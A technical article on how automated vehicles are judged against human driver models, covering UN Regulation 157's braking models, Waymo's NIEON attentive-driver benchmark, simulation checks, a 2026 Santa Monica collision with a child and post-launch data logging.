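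The simpler model described above did not brake at all in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked a median of 0.5 s later than the humans and crashed three times. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model starts timing its reaction when the other car reaches a fixed position and always takes the same time to react, whereas people respond faster when the danger is more urgent. The model also waits until the time to collision is below 2 s. By the formula above, braking from there is too late at closing speeds over about 93 km/h, however early the other car began to move.

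The regulation's other model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. It had no crashes, but it braked a median of 0.7 s earlier than the humans. In five events it braked more than 2 s earlier, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. With no crashes in the 24 events that would otherwise have ended in one, the 3/n bound rules out only crash rates above about 12%.

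Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model that brakes late sets a standard that is too low, and the model that brakes early sets one that is probably too high. The early model slows for every small drift, so it may already be out of danger when the other car suddenly swerves in. It therefore counts some crashes as preventable when a careful person could not have prevented them. The volunteers were also an imperfect standard for careful driving. Two thirds of those in the sample were under 35, and the study found most of its events by looking for harsh braking, which careful drivers seldom need. A careful driver would probably have braked earlier than they did. If so, the late model is further from careful driving than the comparison with the volunteers suggests, and the early model is closer.

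They want regulators to check such models against both crashes and near-crashes, and to compare when the models brake as well as whether they crash. They would also have the automated car react no later and no earlier than the benchmark, but the limit on reacting early seems unnecessary. Reacting earlier than a person harms nobody unless the car brakes for nothing, and counting nuisance interventions measures that directly.

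### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the pass mark that the robotaxi company set for itself, a model of a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the danger. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo says in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) that no human driver is so consistently attentive.

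NIEON has no fixed reaction time. In real traffic there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. A car that drifts, then signals, then swerves becomes alarming by degrees. The model therefore starts the clock when the other road user first does something surprising and treats the response as a build-up of evidence that action is needed. The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end, and the response time is a straight line:

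response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

With an invented intercept of 0.5 s and slope of 0.6, the modeled driver responds after 0.62 s to a pedestrian who runs out within 0.2 s, and after 1.7 s to a slow lane change that takes 2 s to become clear. The simpler Regulation 157 driver would take 1.15 s in both cases.

Raising or lowering the intercept is like choosing a slower-reacting or faster-reacting share of human drivers. Waymo uses a lower intercept for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which sets a stricter standard. The simulated driver also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, which no real driver can do.

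In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to someone else's mistake. For the launch of its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared its software with NIEON in over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and it did. A single average could have hidden poor results with cyclists, for example, behind good results with cars. But Waymo sets the standard for its own software, because it chooses the intercept.

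A related model gives some support to building a driver model around surprise. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), simulated drivers' median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of those of human participants. The simulated times varied less, though, and in one scenario about a tenth of the humans crashed without any noticeable reaction, which the model did not reproduce. Such a model can serve as a standard of good driving, but a time-out based on it would not account for drivers who never respond.

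### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

These models start the clock at a surprising event, so they cannot be used to judge how fast the car should have been going beforehand. A collision outside a school raised this question. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

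Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting the pedestrian, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both braked at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second sooner, which accounts for the whole difference.

Speed mattered at least as much. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car going less than about 16 mph in the same distance. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. A car going 15 mph that began braking at the same point would probably not have hit her.

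Koopman, a safety researcher, told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run and avoided the panic stop. Koopman also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues more generally that a crash that was physically unavoidable in its last second may have been avoidable a few seconds before. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the hour, the school and the children nearby.

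NIEON was not meant to judge caution. Kusano and colleagues limit the test to urgent responses to other people's surprising actions and say that Waymo uses other methods alongside it. This is a fair defence of the test, but it does little to justify the press statement, which used the model's 14 mph figure to put the crash "in perspective".

Regulators can fill the gap in two ways. The first is to score ordinary driving, which *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) proposes because scenario tests concentrate on avoiding collisions. The second is to add a target for the overall accident rate, which European Union rules express as accidents per hour of driving, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Measuring the accident rate exposes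 a car that reacts very well to emergencies it should have avoided, but the 3/n bound means the measurement takes a very long time.

### What simulation adds

Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous, rare or slow to run on a road. Waymo has to run its 13,000 scenarios within several weeks of each candidate software release. Most use sensor data that it recorded on test tracks, and others are wholly artificial. The company could also repeat the entire set in simulated light fog. Because the scenarios stay the same, engineers can compare one version with the next. In one release, the car braked earlier and harder for pedestrians in one group of scenarios instead of passing close by, but it had more simulated collisions in that group. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged because the car still passed the test.

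A simulator has to reproduce delays as well as scenes. Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so it adds a delay for each software module, set at the 95th percentile of the delays the company measured on the road. This overstates the total delay in ordinary cycles, because the modules are seldom all slow at once, but it leaves out the slowest 5% of each module's measured delays. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo checks the computing hardware in a separate programme, so the reviewer should also ask for those results.

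To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. Even if all 70 results matched, the 3/n bound would rule out only a disagreement rate above about one in 23.

The simulated collision count also omits impacts to the car's rear and collisions while the car is stopped. The method does not estimate whether a sudden stop would cause a crash behind the car, which is the main danger of false braking, and it does not cover sensor failures.

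The largest gap in testing is situations that nobody thought of. Before the launch, Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. Its scenario library did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing cases. To judge whether the library is becoming complete, a reviewer would also need to know what share of each later batch is new.

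Regulation 157 allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage but does not accept it as a substitute for its physical tests. Simulated people are an even weaker substitute, because their response times are whatever the programmer assumed.

### What to record after the car is on sale

Response times measured before launch come from volunteers, so the first thousand real requests will be better evidence. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each transition demand and the reason for it, how the driver switched the system off, any driver input that the car suppressed, and the start of emergency and minimal risk manoeuvres. Each entry includes the software version.

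The recorder's purpose is to establish what passed between the driver and the system, and its clock is too coarse for setting time-outs. It records whole seconds and may be wrong by one second. Even if the clock's error is the same for both events, a response logged as 5 s could have taken anything from just over 4 s to just under 6. In the illustrative distribution, 78% of drivers have responded by the lower figure and 94% by the upper. A designer therefore needs a second log, in milliseconds:

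| What to record | What it can correct |
|---|---|
| When the car detected the hazard, and its estimate of the last safe moment | The safety margin |
| When the alert began, and the driver's first touch and first effective action | The response-time curve |
| When a remote helper's answer left and when it arrived | The allowance for the link, and staffing |
| Answers that came after the time-out | Whether a longer wait would help |
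| The braking the car achieved and its closest distance to the hazard | The assumed braking rate |
| Whether the hazard turned out to be real | The rate of nuisance interventions |

Drivers who did not answer in time must stay in the data, recorded as "longer than 5.0 s". Dropping them would cut the average in the illustrative distribution from 3.1 s to 2.6 s. Late answers must also be interpreted cautiously, because the car is braking by then, and braking is itself a strong alert.

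The designer should decide before launch what result would require a change. On the motorway, the curve predicts that about 33 of every 300 drivers will miss the 5.0 s time-out. If 50 miss it, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the car should ask the driver earlier or start slowing while it waits.
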